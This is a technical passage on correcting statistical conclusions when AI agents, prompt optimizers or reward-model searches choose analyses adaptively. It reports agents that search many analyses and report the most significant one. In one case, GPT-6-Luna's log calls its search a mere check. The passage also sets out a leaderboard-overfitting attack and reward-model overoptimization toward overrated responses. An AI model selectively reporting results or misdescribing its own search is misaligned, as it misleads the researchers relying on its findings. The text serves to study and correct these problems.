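The researchers draw the subsamples without replacement because an ordinary bootstrap sample repeats some observations, and an agent that inspects the data may notice the duplicates and behave differently. In early trials, agents spent time on mismatches between the sample size stated in the codebook and the number of rows they received, so the researchers also adjusted the codebooks.

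Running the agent takes much more time and money than sorting the subsamples. In some experiments, choosing an analysis took up to 157,000 times as long as running it. The simulations used 240 or 640 replays per dataset, and the two applications used 1,000 and 3,000. Miao and colleagues paid about \$1.68 per agent run. At that price, 240 replays would cost about \$400 and 3,000 about \$5,000.

Earlier methods also learned selection probabilities by rerunning a black box. Markovic and colleagues in 2019, and Liu and colleagues in 2022, assumed that the selection depends on the data only through a normally distributed summary that the analyst specifies. For the lasso, this could be the products of the predictors with the outcome. A coding agent may violate this assumption because it can react to anything in the files. A 2025 method by Liu and Panigrahi drops the assumption but needs simulated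 datasets in which the null hypothesis is true. The hypothesis that a programme doesn't affect employment isn't enough to determine how to simulate participants' ages or health.

The replay method doesn't need a summary or a simulator, because a valid p-value is uniform under its null hypothesis whatever the rest of the data look like. This reasoning builds on *Selective inference is easier with p-values*. However, the method provides only a test of one hypothesis. A confidence interval would require repeating the procedure for many possible effect sizes.

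### Error rates and power after the correction

The researchers first tried the method on a simple selection rule whose multiplier they could calculate exactly. The estimated correction led to the same decision as the exact one in 96.2% of datasets when they used 25 replays per group, and in 99.8% when they used 1,000.

They then applied it to GPT-6-Luna. To allow for the limited number of replays, their test rejects the null hypothesis only if a 95% upper bound on the corrected p-value is below 0.05. In the trial without effects, the test reduced the rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1% with 640 replays per dataset. They also used data from three published economics studies, either scrambling the treatment or adding an imaginary one, and the rate fell from 97.1% to 5.9%.

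The median multiplier in the simulated trial was 19, close to the multiplier of 20 for an agent that reports an analysis only if it is significant. This median excludes analyses that the replays did not pick in both groups. In 19 of the 99 datasets, no replay picked the original analysis. The method then counts the result as not significant, which helps keep the error rate low. Among the other 80 datasets, the error rate was about 6%.

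The correction reduces statistical power. When the researchers added a real effect on employment of 6.2 percentage points, a test specified in advance detected it 79% of the time, while the replay test gave a significant result 49% of the time. For an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%. Part of the loss occurred because the agent sometimes reported an outcome that the programme didn't affect.

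Splitting the data in half would work about as well here. If the agent saw half the participants and chose employment at 12 months, a test on the other half would detect the two effects about 50% and 86% of the time. Splitting would require no replays or assumptions about the agent, but an agent with half the data would choose an unaffected outcome more often. Replay is more useful when the agent has already seen all the data or when the dataset is too small to split.

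### Minimum wages and immigration

David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 minimum-wage study compared 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, and neighbouring Pennsylvania, which hadn't. Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna the study's data and asked for the most statistically compelling finding that it could justify. It reported that the minimum-wage increase had raised employment by 2.97 workers per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025.

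Replays picked the same analysis 12.6% of the time when its p-value was at least as low as the original, and 7.2% of the time otherwise. The multiplier is therefore

$$\frac{0.126}{0.025\times0.126+0.975\times0.072}\approx1.72,$$

and the corrected p-value is 0.043. Its upper bound is 0.052, so the finding narrowly fails the test. Two stronger GPT models had multipliers of 1.79 and 1.98.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of 1.00, because it picked the same analysis in about 90% of replays regardless of the p-value. In nearly all of them, it declined to lead with the most significant result. It named the original study in 19% of replays, but disguising the data barely changed the multiplier. On a different task, it reported significant findings in 74% of the trials without effects, so a multiplier from one task is a poor guide to behavior on another.

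For the immigration question, the prompt was written as if by a researcher working with pro-immigration groups. GPT-6-Luna ran the same regression for six kinds of welfare support and chose support for the unemployed, because "it has the clearest negative estimate". The p-value was 0.012. In its log, the model described the other five regressions as a check, not a search for results, but in replays it picked this analysis more often when the result looked significant. With a multiplier of 2.42, the corrected p-value is 0.030, and the finding passes the test.

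Miao and colleagues propose a different measure, the m-value, which shows how extreme a result is among the analyses that agents with various beliefs would run on the same data. In this example it was 0.23, which is unremarkable. The two measures differ because a result can be typical of what agents find in one dataset even if the agent would have reported something else had the data come out differently.

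### Why the agents' own corrections fail

Agents often correct for multiple testing without being asked. In the trials without effects, three of the four agents did so for nearly all their significant findings, and GPT-6-Luna did so for 58%. But they never returned the corrected p-value as the main result.

The corrected value wouldn't provide a guarantee either. A Bonferroni correction is valid when the list of analyses is fixed in advance, but an agent counts only the tests it ran. If it plots eighteen outcomes, sees one promising difference and tests only that, it counts one test, even though it would have tested a different outcome if the plots had looked different.

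On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests, and correcting for them raised the p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. This correction removed the finding, but it wasn't valid because the agent's list was too short. At least a quarter of the agent's replays reported an analysis that wasn't among the original 26. The replays reported 129 different analyses in all, and a Bonferroni correction for only 38 would raise the p-value to 1. On subsamples of the same data, the agent's count ranged from 6 to 194. The replay method gave a corrected p-value of 0.053.

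A fixed list can also charge too much for a particular analysis. If all $K$ null hypotheses on the list are true, then

$$\sum_k P(\hat k=k)\,\lambda_k(t)=\sum_k P(\hat k=k\mid p_k\le t)\le K .$$

The average multiplier, weighted by how often the agent reports each analysis, is therefore at most Bonferroni's factor $K$. In the immigration example, a correction for six outcomes would give a p-value of 0.074, compared with 0.030 from replay. But an analysis that the agent reports rarely, and mostly when it is significant, can have a multiplier above $K$. The same gap between unconditional and conditional guarantees affects Bonferroni intervals for an unlikely winner.

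### Where the assumptions break

The method assumes that the multiplier is about the same for subsamples as for the full data, or at least no smaller. This can fail when the agent's choice depends on effects that are noticeable only in the full data. For example, the agent may notice an outcome with a modest real effect among 2,000 participants but not among 200. In the subsamples, the agent then chooses without considering that outcome, so the replays measure the wrong multiplier. Running more replays makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this error.

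Each subsample must also be a small share of the data. The full dataset isn't typical, because it led the agent to this analysis, and large subsamples share its peculiarities. If the agent picks an analysis one time in ten and each subsample contains a tenth of the data, the theoretical bound still allows the reselection rate to be wrong by up to 34 percentage points. Both applications used subsamples of more than a third of the data, so the evidence that the method works at realistic sizes comes mainly from the simulations.

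The researcher must write the prompt before seeing the data and not change it afterward. A researcher who reads the first answer and asks the agent to try another outcome becomes part of the selection procedure, and nobody can rerun a person's decisions the way they can rerun the agent's. The same applies to a researcher who runs the agent five times and keeps the best report.

The agent must also describe its analysis accurately and judge correctly whether two analyses match. Gunsilius and colleagues used a stronger model to check the matches in the minimum-wage application, but their proofs assume this accuracy, and also that each analysis has one fixed way of calculating its p-value. If the agent tries several kinds of standard error and keeps the most favourable, those analyses still count as matching, so the correction doesn't account for that part of the search.

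### Preregistering for the next language model

Researchers also use language models to produce the data, for example by labelling thousands of texts. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models with several prompt wordings on labelling tasks from published studies. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. If someone has chosen the labels to suit the conclusion, correcting the later statistical analysis doesn't help.

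Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers publish their prompts, settings, analysis plan and criteria for eligible future models, then run the study on the first eligible model released afterwards. Because that model doesn't exist yet when they publish the plan, researchers can't tune their prompts to it. Between August 2025 and May 2026, the median wait for an eligible model would have been about ten days.

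They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models looked for AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, which were presumably all written by humans. In the other, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, when neither day was lower on average. The tests covered 20 models and 11 configurations of prompts and settings. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, it failed to do so on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. In a preregistered test, 6 of 7 false effects failed to carry over.

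In the diary test, the next model blocked 73% of false effects, which is close to what chance alone would give. A false effect meant choosing the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs. A model guessing at random would do that 31% of the time, so the next model would block 69% of false effects even if all of them were luck. The protocol works well against lucky configurations, but it would not block an error that successive models share.

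It also doesn't solve the problem of an agent that chooses its own analysis. The next model would receive the same dataset, and the chance pattern that made one outcome look promising could lead it to choose that outcome too.

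## Searches that return to the same data many times

A holdout works only if it played no part in the selection, but automated searches usually use the same data more than once. A prompt tuner scores a prompt, changes it and scores it again on the same questions, sometimes thousands of times. Computer scientists call this adaptive data analysis, because each new candidate depends on the results for earlier ones.

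If someone fixes $k$ classifiers before scoring them on $n$ labelled examples, Bonferroni-corrected confidence intervals cover them all, and the width of the intervals grows slowly with $k$, like $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. The correction doesn't cover a new classifier built from those scores, because that classifier wasn't among the $k$ fixed in advance.

### Climbing a leaderboard with random guesses

Machine-learning competitions rank entries by their accuracy on a test set whose labels the organizer keeps secret. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how a competitor can climb such a leaderboard without learning anything about the task. When every label is 0 or 1, the attack has three steps:

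1. Submit $k$ lists of random guesses.
2. Throw away the lists that score below 50%.
3. Submit the majority vote of the remaining lists.

The score of a random list has a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt n)$. The lists that survive the second step score $0.4/\sqrt n$ above one half on average, so on any given test example each is right with probability $1/2 + 0.4/\sqrt n$. That advantage is tiny, but about $k/2$ lists share it, and they make their mistakes independently. The majority vote is therefore right with probability of about

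$$\Phi\big(0.56\sqrt{k/n}\big),$$

which is roughly $0.23\sqrt{k/n}$ above one half when $k$ is much smaller than $n$. The table shows what happens with 1,000 test examples. The third column is the 95% Hoeffding margin that would cover $k$ lists fixed in advance.

| Random lists | Average score of the best list | Margin for a fixed set of lists | Average score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
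| 100 | 54.0% | 6.4 points | 57.1% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 7.3 points | 71.4% |
| 10,000 | 56.1% | 8.0 points | 96.3% |

The true accuracy is always 50%. After 1,000 lists, the majority vote's score is 21 points too high, about three times the margin that would have covered all the lists themselves.

Rounding published scores is a weak defence, because the attack works even if each score is off by up to $1/\sqrt n$, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 examples. The competition platform Kaggle published scores to five decimal places, which is far more precise than the attack needs. The same problem can arise without anyone cheating, because a tuner that combines features of whichever prompts scored well also adds up small amounts of luck.

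### Counting what the search has learned

The attack uses only one bit from each score, which is whether it was above or below 50%. Once the random lists are fixed, $k$ such answers can lead to at most $2^k$ different majority votes. A Bonferroni correction over all of them has a half-width of

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2+\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

which grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$, the same rate as the attack. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, apply this argument to any analysis whose results fit into a few bits. It doesn't matter how the searcher invents candidates, only how many different answers the data could have given.

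Daniel Russo and James Zou proved a related bound on the average bias. If each candidate's estimate has a normal error with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\big|E[Y_{\hat k}-\mu_{\hat k}]\big| \le \sigma\sqrt{2I},$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, in nats, between the choice and the estimates. The reason is that shifting the mean of a normal error by $\delta$ standard deviations takes a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at least $\delta^2/2$. If learning that candidate $k$ won changes the distribution of its error by a divergence $D_k$, the average error given that win is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2D_k}$. The average of $D_k$ over the possible winners is at most $I$, which gives the bound.

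A choice among $m$ candidates carries at most $\ln m$ nats of information about the data. For sixteen equally good prompts, the bound on the bias is $2.35\sigma$, and the actual bias is $1.77\sigma$. If one of the sixteen wins 99% of the time, the choice carries at most 0.08 nats and the bound falls to $0.41\sigma$. For $k$ yes-or-no answers about a classifier's accuracy, the bound is $0.59\sqrt{k/n}$, so the majority-vote attack produces more than a third of the largest possible bias.

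A small average bias doesn't rule out rare large errors. Suppose an estimate would be badly wrong one time in a million on fresh data. Dwork and colleagues point out that if the search's result shares one bit of mutual information with the data, the probability of that error can still be as high as 2.5%. They therefore define a stricter measure, max-information. One bit of max-information can at most double the probability of any error, here to two in a million. Max-information adds up over successive analyses, so a team can keep a running total.

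### How far noise can help

Differential privacy, developed to protect the people in a database, limits what a search can learn. An algorithm is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if changing any one record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. Such an algorithm can't overfit much, because overfitting means relying on the peculiarities of particular records. Dwork and colleagues prove that if an $\varepsilon$-private search picks what to measure, the average in the data exceeds the true average by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $e^{-3\varepsilon^2n/4}$, provided that $\varepsilon^2 n$ is not too small. With 4,000 records and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this bound is about one in 1,800.

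The usual way to make scores private is to add random noise to each one. An organizer who does this can answer on the order of $n^2$ adaptive queries before the answers become useless, compared with about $n$ when the scores are exact. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) notes that $n^2$ is nearly the best any efficient algorithm can do for arbitrary queries.

Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman, followed by Thomas Steinke and Ullman, proved the matching limit in 2014. No efficient algorithm can stay accurate on more than $n^{2+o(1)}$ adaptively chosen queries, assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography depends on them. The attacker in the proof knows the true distribution and encrypts its queries so that the algorithm can decrypt their values only for the records in its sample. The algorithm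 therefore has to answer from its sample, and its answers gradually reveal which records the sample contains. With unlimited computing time, an algorithm could answer exponentially many queries accurately.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues get past the $n^2$ limit by answering a narrower question. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, lets the analyst study a training set freely but controls all access to the holdout. For each candidate the analyst submits, it does the following:

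1. Compute the candidate's average score on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, return the training score.
3. Otherwise, return the holdout score plus fresh noise, and deduct one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

When a candidate doesn't overfit, the analyst learns only that the two scores were close. The number of candidates can therefore be exponential in $n$, as long as the number that overfit is at most of order $n^2$.

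Suppose a competitor tries the majority-vote attack on Thresholdout with 4,000 examples in each set and a threshold of 4 points. The two scores of a random list typically differ by about 1 point, so the competitor nearly always gets back the training score, which is useless for overfitting the holdout. A majority vote built from these training scores does well on the training set but scores about 50% on the holdout. Thresholdout then returns a number near 50% and deducts one unit from the competitor's budget.

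A second algorithm, SparseValidate, allows any yes-or-no question about the holdout, such as whether accuracy is at least 80%, but limits how many answers can indicate a problem. If at most five of 1,000 answers can do so, there are about $8\times10^{12}$ possible sequences of answers, instead of $2^{1000}$. With 4,000 holdout examples, the limit reduces the 95% Hoeffding margin covering all results the search could have produced from 29.5 points to 6.5.

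Both algorithms need to control access to the data. An AI agent that can open the holdout file isn't bound by either.

### The Ladder

A leaderboard has to reveal even less information, because it only shows the best score so far. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm publishes a new score, rounded to a multiple of a step $\eta$, only if the score beats the previous best by more than $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the previous best.

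Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, there are at most about $1/\eta$ improvements. The times and sizes of these improvements describe the whole competition, which takes about $\log(k/\eta)/\eta$ bits for $k$ submissions. The sampling error over all possible histories is then about $\sqrt{\log(k/\eta)/(\eta n)}$. Choosing $\eta$ so that this error roughly equals the step size $\eta$ gives a total error of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. No leaderboard can do better than order $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, even if the competitors fix all their classifiers in advance.

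The guarantee is loose at realistic sizes. With 4,000 examples and 1,000 submissions, the formula limits the error only to about 22 points, while the majority-vote attack would inflate an ordinary leaderboard by 11. The Ladder did much better than its guarantee in simulations. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets the step automatically, publishing a score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two entries. Against an attack adapted to it, the remaining bias was no larger than the amount by which the best random list would beat chance, which is about 2.6 points for 1,000 lists.

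They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition with 200 teams. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as the original, which had hardly overfitted. Their explanation is that competitors who use the leaderboard only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best in effect follow the Ladder's rule.

The guarantee weakens if one competitor uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that with $M$ accounts, keeping the error within $\epsilon$ requires a number of examples proportional to $M/\epsilon^3$, up to logarithmic factors. Ten copies of an AI agent that each get their own feedback and share what they learn would count as ten accounts.

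### Intervals after a stable selection

These algorithms keep published scores close to the truth. Zrnic and Jordan (2022), in *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability*, use the same ideas to build confidence intervals. They call a selection rule $\eta$-stable if someone who knows the rule and the true distribution, but hasn't seen the data, could imitate it well. Specifically, for nearly all datasets, the probability of each choice must be at most $e^\eta$ times its probability under the imitation. (This $\eta$ is unrelated to the Ladder's step.)

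The corrected interval is an ordinary interval computed with error rate $\alpha e^{-\eta}$. Because the imitator's choice is independent of the data, the interval for that choice misses the true value with probability at most $\alpha e^{-\eta}$. The real selection can increase this probability by a factor of at most $e^\eta$, so it is still at most $\alpha$. For $\eta = 1$, the half-width of a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to 2.36 standard errors. A further small allowance covers the unusual datasets for which the imitation is poor.

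A selection rule becomes stable when the selector adds noise to the scores before choosing. Zrnic and Jordan use Laplace noise, but selecting a single winner this way requires a lot of it. With sixteen prompts and a standard error of 2 points, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 7.6 points before the interval is shorter than the Bonferroni interval. With that much noise, the choice between prompts that differ by a few points would be almost random. In tests by Perry and colleagues with equally good candidates, data fission gave much shorter intervals than the stability method for the same noisy selection, at every noise level and number of candidates they tried.

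Stability is more useful in other settings, such as time series that can't be split, because it doesn't require independent observations. It depends on both the rule's sensitivity and the amount of noise the selector adds. With the same noise, $\eta$ is a tenth as large for a rule based on the average of 100 observations as for a rule based on a single one. In a regression simulation with 50 observations, Zrnic and Jordan's method chose better predictors than data splitting, with intervals of about the same width.

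### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Self-improving language-model systems are adaptive searches that often use very little data. In Hu and Tang's experiments, a model received its current instruction and four questions it had answered wrongly, then wrote four new instructions. The system scored these on a fixed set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. It repeated this for 20 rounds. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 questions that never influenced the search.

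Their pre-registered runs used Qwen2.5 models on three tasks: classifying questions by the type of answer they seek (TREC), classifying messages from bank customers (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). In these runs, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 reused questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the systems' own scores rose by 12.5 points while their real accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

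In runs where the researchers measured every candidate on the separate questions, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites after the first round were better than the instruction they would have replaced. Using more questions to select an instruction helped on TREC, where the smaller model's real gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but did not detectably help on GSM8K.

Two widely used prompt optimizers gave similarly misleading scores. GEPA repeatedly rewrites an instruction after a language model analyzes the instruction's failures, while MIPROv2 searches among instructions that a model generates at the start. The table compares each optimizer's improvement on the validation questions with its real improvement, in percentage points.

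| Optimizer and task | 16 questions: reported | 16 questions: real | 256 questions: reported | 256 questions: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GEPA's real gains were not detectably larger with 256 questions than with 16, perhaps because with the smaller set it could try about ten times as many programs within the same budget. A small set can therefore be good enough for finding a better program even when its scores are useless for reporting the size of the gain. When GEPA started from a program it had already optimized, the further gain measured on 16 questions was 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

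### Why stricter acceptance rules didn't help

Hu and Tang found that requiring stronger evidence before accepting a change did not reliably beat keeping whatever scored better. They tried a significance test, a rule that picks a winner on half the questions and confirms it on the other half, and a Bayesian rule calibrated on earlier runs. With 16 questions, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points lower on average and the confirmation rule 1.6 points lower, though neither difference was statistically significant. The significance test rejected so many good changes that it lost 7.4 points on TREC with one model and 12.3 with the other.

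For single decisions on fresh questions, the Bayesian rule did gain 0.77 points per decision over the simple rule, but reusing the questions may remove this advantage. The current instruction was selected partly because it got lucky on these questions, so its score is inflated, and every challenger has to beat that score. This makes the simple rule stricter than it looks, and adding a second requirement may only block real improvements.

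Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. With 16 questions, the measured gain from replacing an already selected instruction was too high by 5.2 points on average. Their model predicts an excess of 9.7 points for fresh questions. In a test with only three runs, drawing new questions every round doubled the number of accepted changes but reduced the final gain from 21.3 to 14.4 points. Neither result shows that lock-in was the cause.

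Measuring the result without bias is easier than improving the search. Hu and Tang tested only the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions, which took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the search had used with 16 questions. This check removed an average bias of 10.8 points from the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The remaining error is still about as large as a typical gain, and detecting an improvement of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

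### When reusing the data is safe

When luck inflates an incumbent's score, the incumbent is harder to replace, which can also protect against releasing an update that is no better. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, study a company that scores several models on a panel of items, keeps the best one and trains an updated version of it. Before releasing the update, the company wants to know whether it is really better. If the company reuses the panel, the old model's inflated score makes the update look worse by comparison.

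Reusing items also saves money because the old model's answers to them are already recorded. With 256 new evaluations, the two models can be compared on 256 reused items but only 128 fresh ones, since both models have to answer each fresh item.

The test uses only the items that exactly one of the two models gets right. Let $b$ be the number that only the new model gets right, and $c$ the number that only the old one gets right. If the models are equally good, each of these items is like a fair coin toss, so the p-value is the probability of at least $b$ heads in $b+c$ tosses. At the 5% level, the company accepts the update if $b = 10$ and $c = 3$ (p = 0.046) but keeps the old model if $b = 9$ and $c = 4$ (p = 0.133).

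Chen and Li prove that if the update is no better than the old model, this test accepts it with probability at most 5%, whichever old model won the selection. This is a conditional guarantee, and it holds under four conditions:

- The items are independent draws from one population, as are any fresh items added to the panel.
- Selection and testing both score each answer as right or wrong, by the same rule.
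- The old model won by having the highest score on the panel, with a fixed rule for ties.
- The training data, settings and random seeds for every possible update were fixed without using the panel.

The models' results on a given item may depend on each other in any way. This matters because versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions.

The proof fixes which items the two models disagree on, but not which model is right on each. If one of these items is changed in the update's favour, the old model is now wrong on it, so its score is lower and it is less likely to have won the selection. Given that the old model won, the disagreements are therefore less likely to favour the update enough for the test to accept it. Since the test is valid without selection, selection can only reduce its error rate.

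Chen and Li construct a case in which reusing the data makes a worse update look slightly better than it is on average, yet the test remains valid, so the guarantee doesn't require the update's gain to be underestimated on average. The test remains valid because the old model's win changes the number of disagreements but doesn't make them more likely to favour the update.

The experiments covered 112 updates of Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, half trained to improve the model and half trained in ways likely to damage it. The old model's winning score was about 2 points too high on average. The table compares the method, which adds fresh items to the reused panel when the budget allows, with a test that uses only fresh items.

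| Task | Training meant to help: accepted with reuse | Accepted with fresh items | Training likely to harm: accepted with reuse | Accepted with fresh items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bank messages | 22 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Inflecting words | 26 of 32 | 28 of 32 | 1 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

The one accepted update in the fourth column was 1.9 points better than the old model on separate test items. Neither experiment showed that reuse leads to more accurate models than fresh testing. Most of the helpful updates gained around 10 points or more, so both tests detected them easily. An earlier set of 112 updates had smaller gains, about 9 points on average. All 112 did better than the old model on the test items, and reuse accepted 99 of them while fresh testing accepted 86.

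Whether reuse has more power depends on how lucky the old model was. In Chen and Li's approximation, when there are just enough new evaluations to cover the panel, the extra comparisons outweigh the handicap if the handicap is less than 29% of the true gain. With a handicap of 1.5 points, reuse would thus have more power for true gains above about 5 points.

Reuse also made it easier to stop early. The company can stop as soon as the remaining items can no longer change the decision. On the bank messages, stopping early saved an average of 96 of the 256 evaluations with reuse and 48 with fresh items.

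The fourth condition excludes most self-improvement loops. If a company trains two updates and uses the panel to pick the better one, luck also inflates the chosen update's score. Chen and Li give an example with 19 items in which neither update is better than the old model, and the test accepts the chosen one 5.3% of the time, compared with 2.8% for an update fixed in advance. Hu and Tang's loops choose the best of four rewrites in every round, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The theorem also covers only one update, so errors can accumulate when a company applies the test to a long series of updates.

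## Policy search guided by a reward model

Fresh questions are enough to check a tuned prompt when each question has a known answer. Short stories and legal advice have no answer key, and people can't rate every response when a training run generates hundreds of thousands. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements, train a reward model to predict them, and search for a policy that the reward model scores highly.

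### From human comparisons to a new policy

The search starts from a language model that already gives reasonable answers, the original policy $\pi_0$. In the usual procedure, which Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe, people see two of its responses to the same prompt $x$ and choose the better one. Developers assume that each response $y$ has a quality $r(x,y)$, and that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability

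$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(x,y)-r(x,y')]}} .$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model. If one response is better by one unit, people choose it 73% of the time. The reward model $\hat r$ is a neural network that outputs one number per response, and training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling. The original policy generates $n$ responses, and the system returns the one with the highest score. A response that outscores a share $u$ of the original policy's responses becomes $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy from the original is therefore $\ln n-(n-1)/n$ nats, or 1.8 for $n=16$ and 4.5 for $n=256$.

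Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the policy's weights instead. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The usual objective is the average score minus a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_0$. Best-of-$n$ can only return one of $n$ samples from the original policy, but hundreds of RLHF updates can make a very rare kind of response common.

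### Sampling noise and model error

Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true value, the average of $r$ over prompts and the policy's responses. Its proxy score $\tilde J(\pi)$ is the same average of $\hat r$. A developer observes only $\hat J$, the average reward-model score on a finite set of prompts. The error in that number has two parts:

$$\hat J-J(\pi)=\underbrace{\hat J-\tilde J(\pi)}_{\text{sampling noise}}+\underbrace{E_\pi[\hat r-r]}_{\text{model error}} .$$

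Using more prompts reduces the sampling noise but not the reward model's error. That error is averaged over the new policy's responses, so it depends on which responses the policy produces.

Suppose a reward model overrates 1% of the original policy's responses by 1 point, perhaps those that cite invented sources, and underrates the rest by 1/99 of a point. Its average error under the original policy is zero. If the optimized policy gives overrated responses half the time, the average error becomes

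$$0.5\times 1-0.5\times\tfrac1{99}\approx 0.495 .$$

With 10,000 fresh prompts and a score standard deviation of 1, the 95% interval is ± 0.02. This interval is valid for the proxy score, but the true value is about fifty standard errors below its centre.

Developers usually check a reward model by the share of held-out human choices it predicts correctly, which would barely reveal this problem. Only 2% of pairs from the original policy contain exactly one overrated response, so the error can lower accuracy by at most two percentage points. Yet even a moderate search can often select overrated responses. If all responses are equally good, best-of-69 sampling returns an overrated one half the time, and a reinforcement-learning policy can reach the same share at a divergence of 1.6 nats from the original policy.

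Some reward model error behaves like ordinary noise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) consider a score that equals true quality plus an independent error. If quality and error are normal, with variances $s^2$ and $e^2$ respectively, responses selected for a high score keep a fraction $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ of their apparent advantage, as in the winner's curse. More optimization then always raises true quality, though by less than the score suggests.

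The true value can fall only if the errors are of another kind. For example, longer answers may be better among the original policy's responses, but not when the optimized policy writes three pages where a paragraph would do. More comparisons of the original policy's responses may not help. Ackermann and colleagues show that even with unlimited comparisons, training finds the network that best fits those responses. A different network will generally fit the new policy's responses better, unless some network reproduces human judgement exactly.

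### Why a separately trained model doesn't remove the bias

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how easily standard checks miss this kind of error. The paper studies treatment policies, not language models. A treatment policy uses characteristics such as age and education to assign each person one of several options, such as a discount, a drug or a city to live in. Past data show how people did under the option they received, but not how they would have done under the others.

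In model-based evaluation, a researcher fits a model $\hat Q(x,t)$ that predicts the outcome of treatment $t$ for a person with characteristics $x$. The researcher then uses it like a reward model, picking treatments with high predictions and reporting the average prediction as the policy's value.

Bastani and colleagues searched the journal *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 and found 55 papers that optimized a decision with an estimated model and reported the improvement. All but two used model-based evaluation, and 35 used the same fitted model to choose the policy and to evaluate it. Nine reported confidence intervals, none of which allowed for the optimization. Many papers gave no justification for the method. The others relied on one or more of four:

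- The model predicts well on held-out data, changes little when refitted to resampled data, and is well calibrated. (Twenty-five papers cited accuracy, nineteen stability and seven calibration.)
- Chance determined who received which treatment in the past data.
- The model family is flexible enough to contain the truth.
- One part of the data trains the model that chooses the policy, and another part trains the model that evaluates it.

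These sound sufficient together. If the second model were unbiased and independent of the first, it would not repeat the errors that had shaped the policy. To test this argument, Bastani and colleagues assume the strictest form of sample splitting, with four separate samples for training the first model, choosing the policy $\hat\pi$, training the second model and evaluating. Let $R(x,t)$ be the second model's error. The estimated value is still too high on average by

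$$E\Big[\sum_t\hat\pi(t\mid X)\,R(X,t)\Big].$$

Splitting the data makes the policy independent of the random part of $R$, which then averages out. But two models of the same kind, trained on samples from the same population, share systematic errors. The policy favours treatments whose rewards the first model overestimates, and the second model tends to overestimate the same ones.

In one example, the outcome rises in proportion to the dose, peaks just below the maximum dose and then drops to zero. Suppose the peak is at 99% of the maximum and the outcome there is 1. A straight line fitted to unlimited data from random doses has a typical error of only 0.06, and a second sample would give the same line. But the line keeps rising, so the policy chooses the full dose, where the predicted outcome is 0.995 and the true outcome is zero.

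The model family in the other example does contain the truth. The outcome depends on a characteristic $x$ and not on which of two cities a person lives in, but nearly everyone in the data lives in city B, so we can't tell from the data whether $x$ matters everywhere or only in B. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, splits the effect evenly between the two explanations. The fitted model then underestimates how badly people with low $x$ will do in city A, so the policy sends them there. If $x$ has a standard deviation of 1 and raises the outcome by one point per unit, the reported gain is 0.2 points and the real gain is zero. Enough data from city A would remove this bias, but the model looks accurate and stable long before that.

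Bastani and colleagues' main test is a simulation of refugee resettlement. Researchers had used model-based evaluation to estimate that assigning refugees to locations by predicted employment would raise employment by 22% to 75%. Bastani and colleagues copied the refugees' characteristics and the 43 locations from one of these studies. But in their simulation, each refugee's chance of finding a job was the sum of a personal part and a location part, with no interaction between the two. So when every location is full, the expected employment rate is the same under every assignment.

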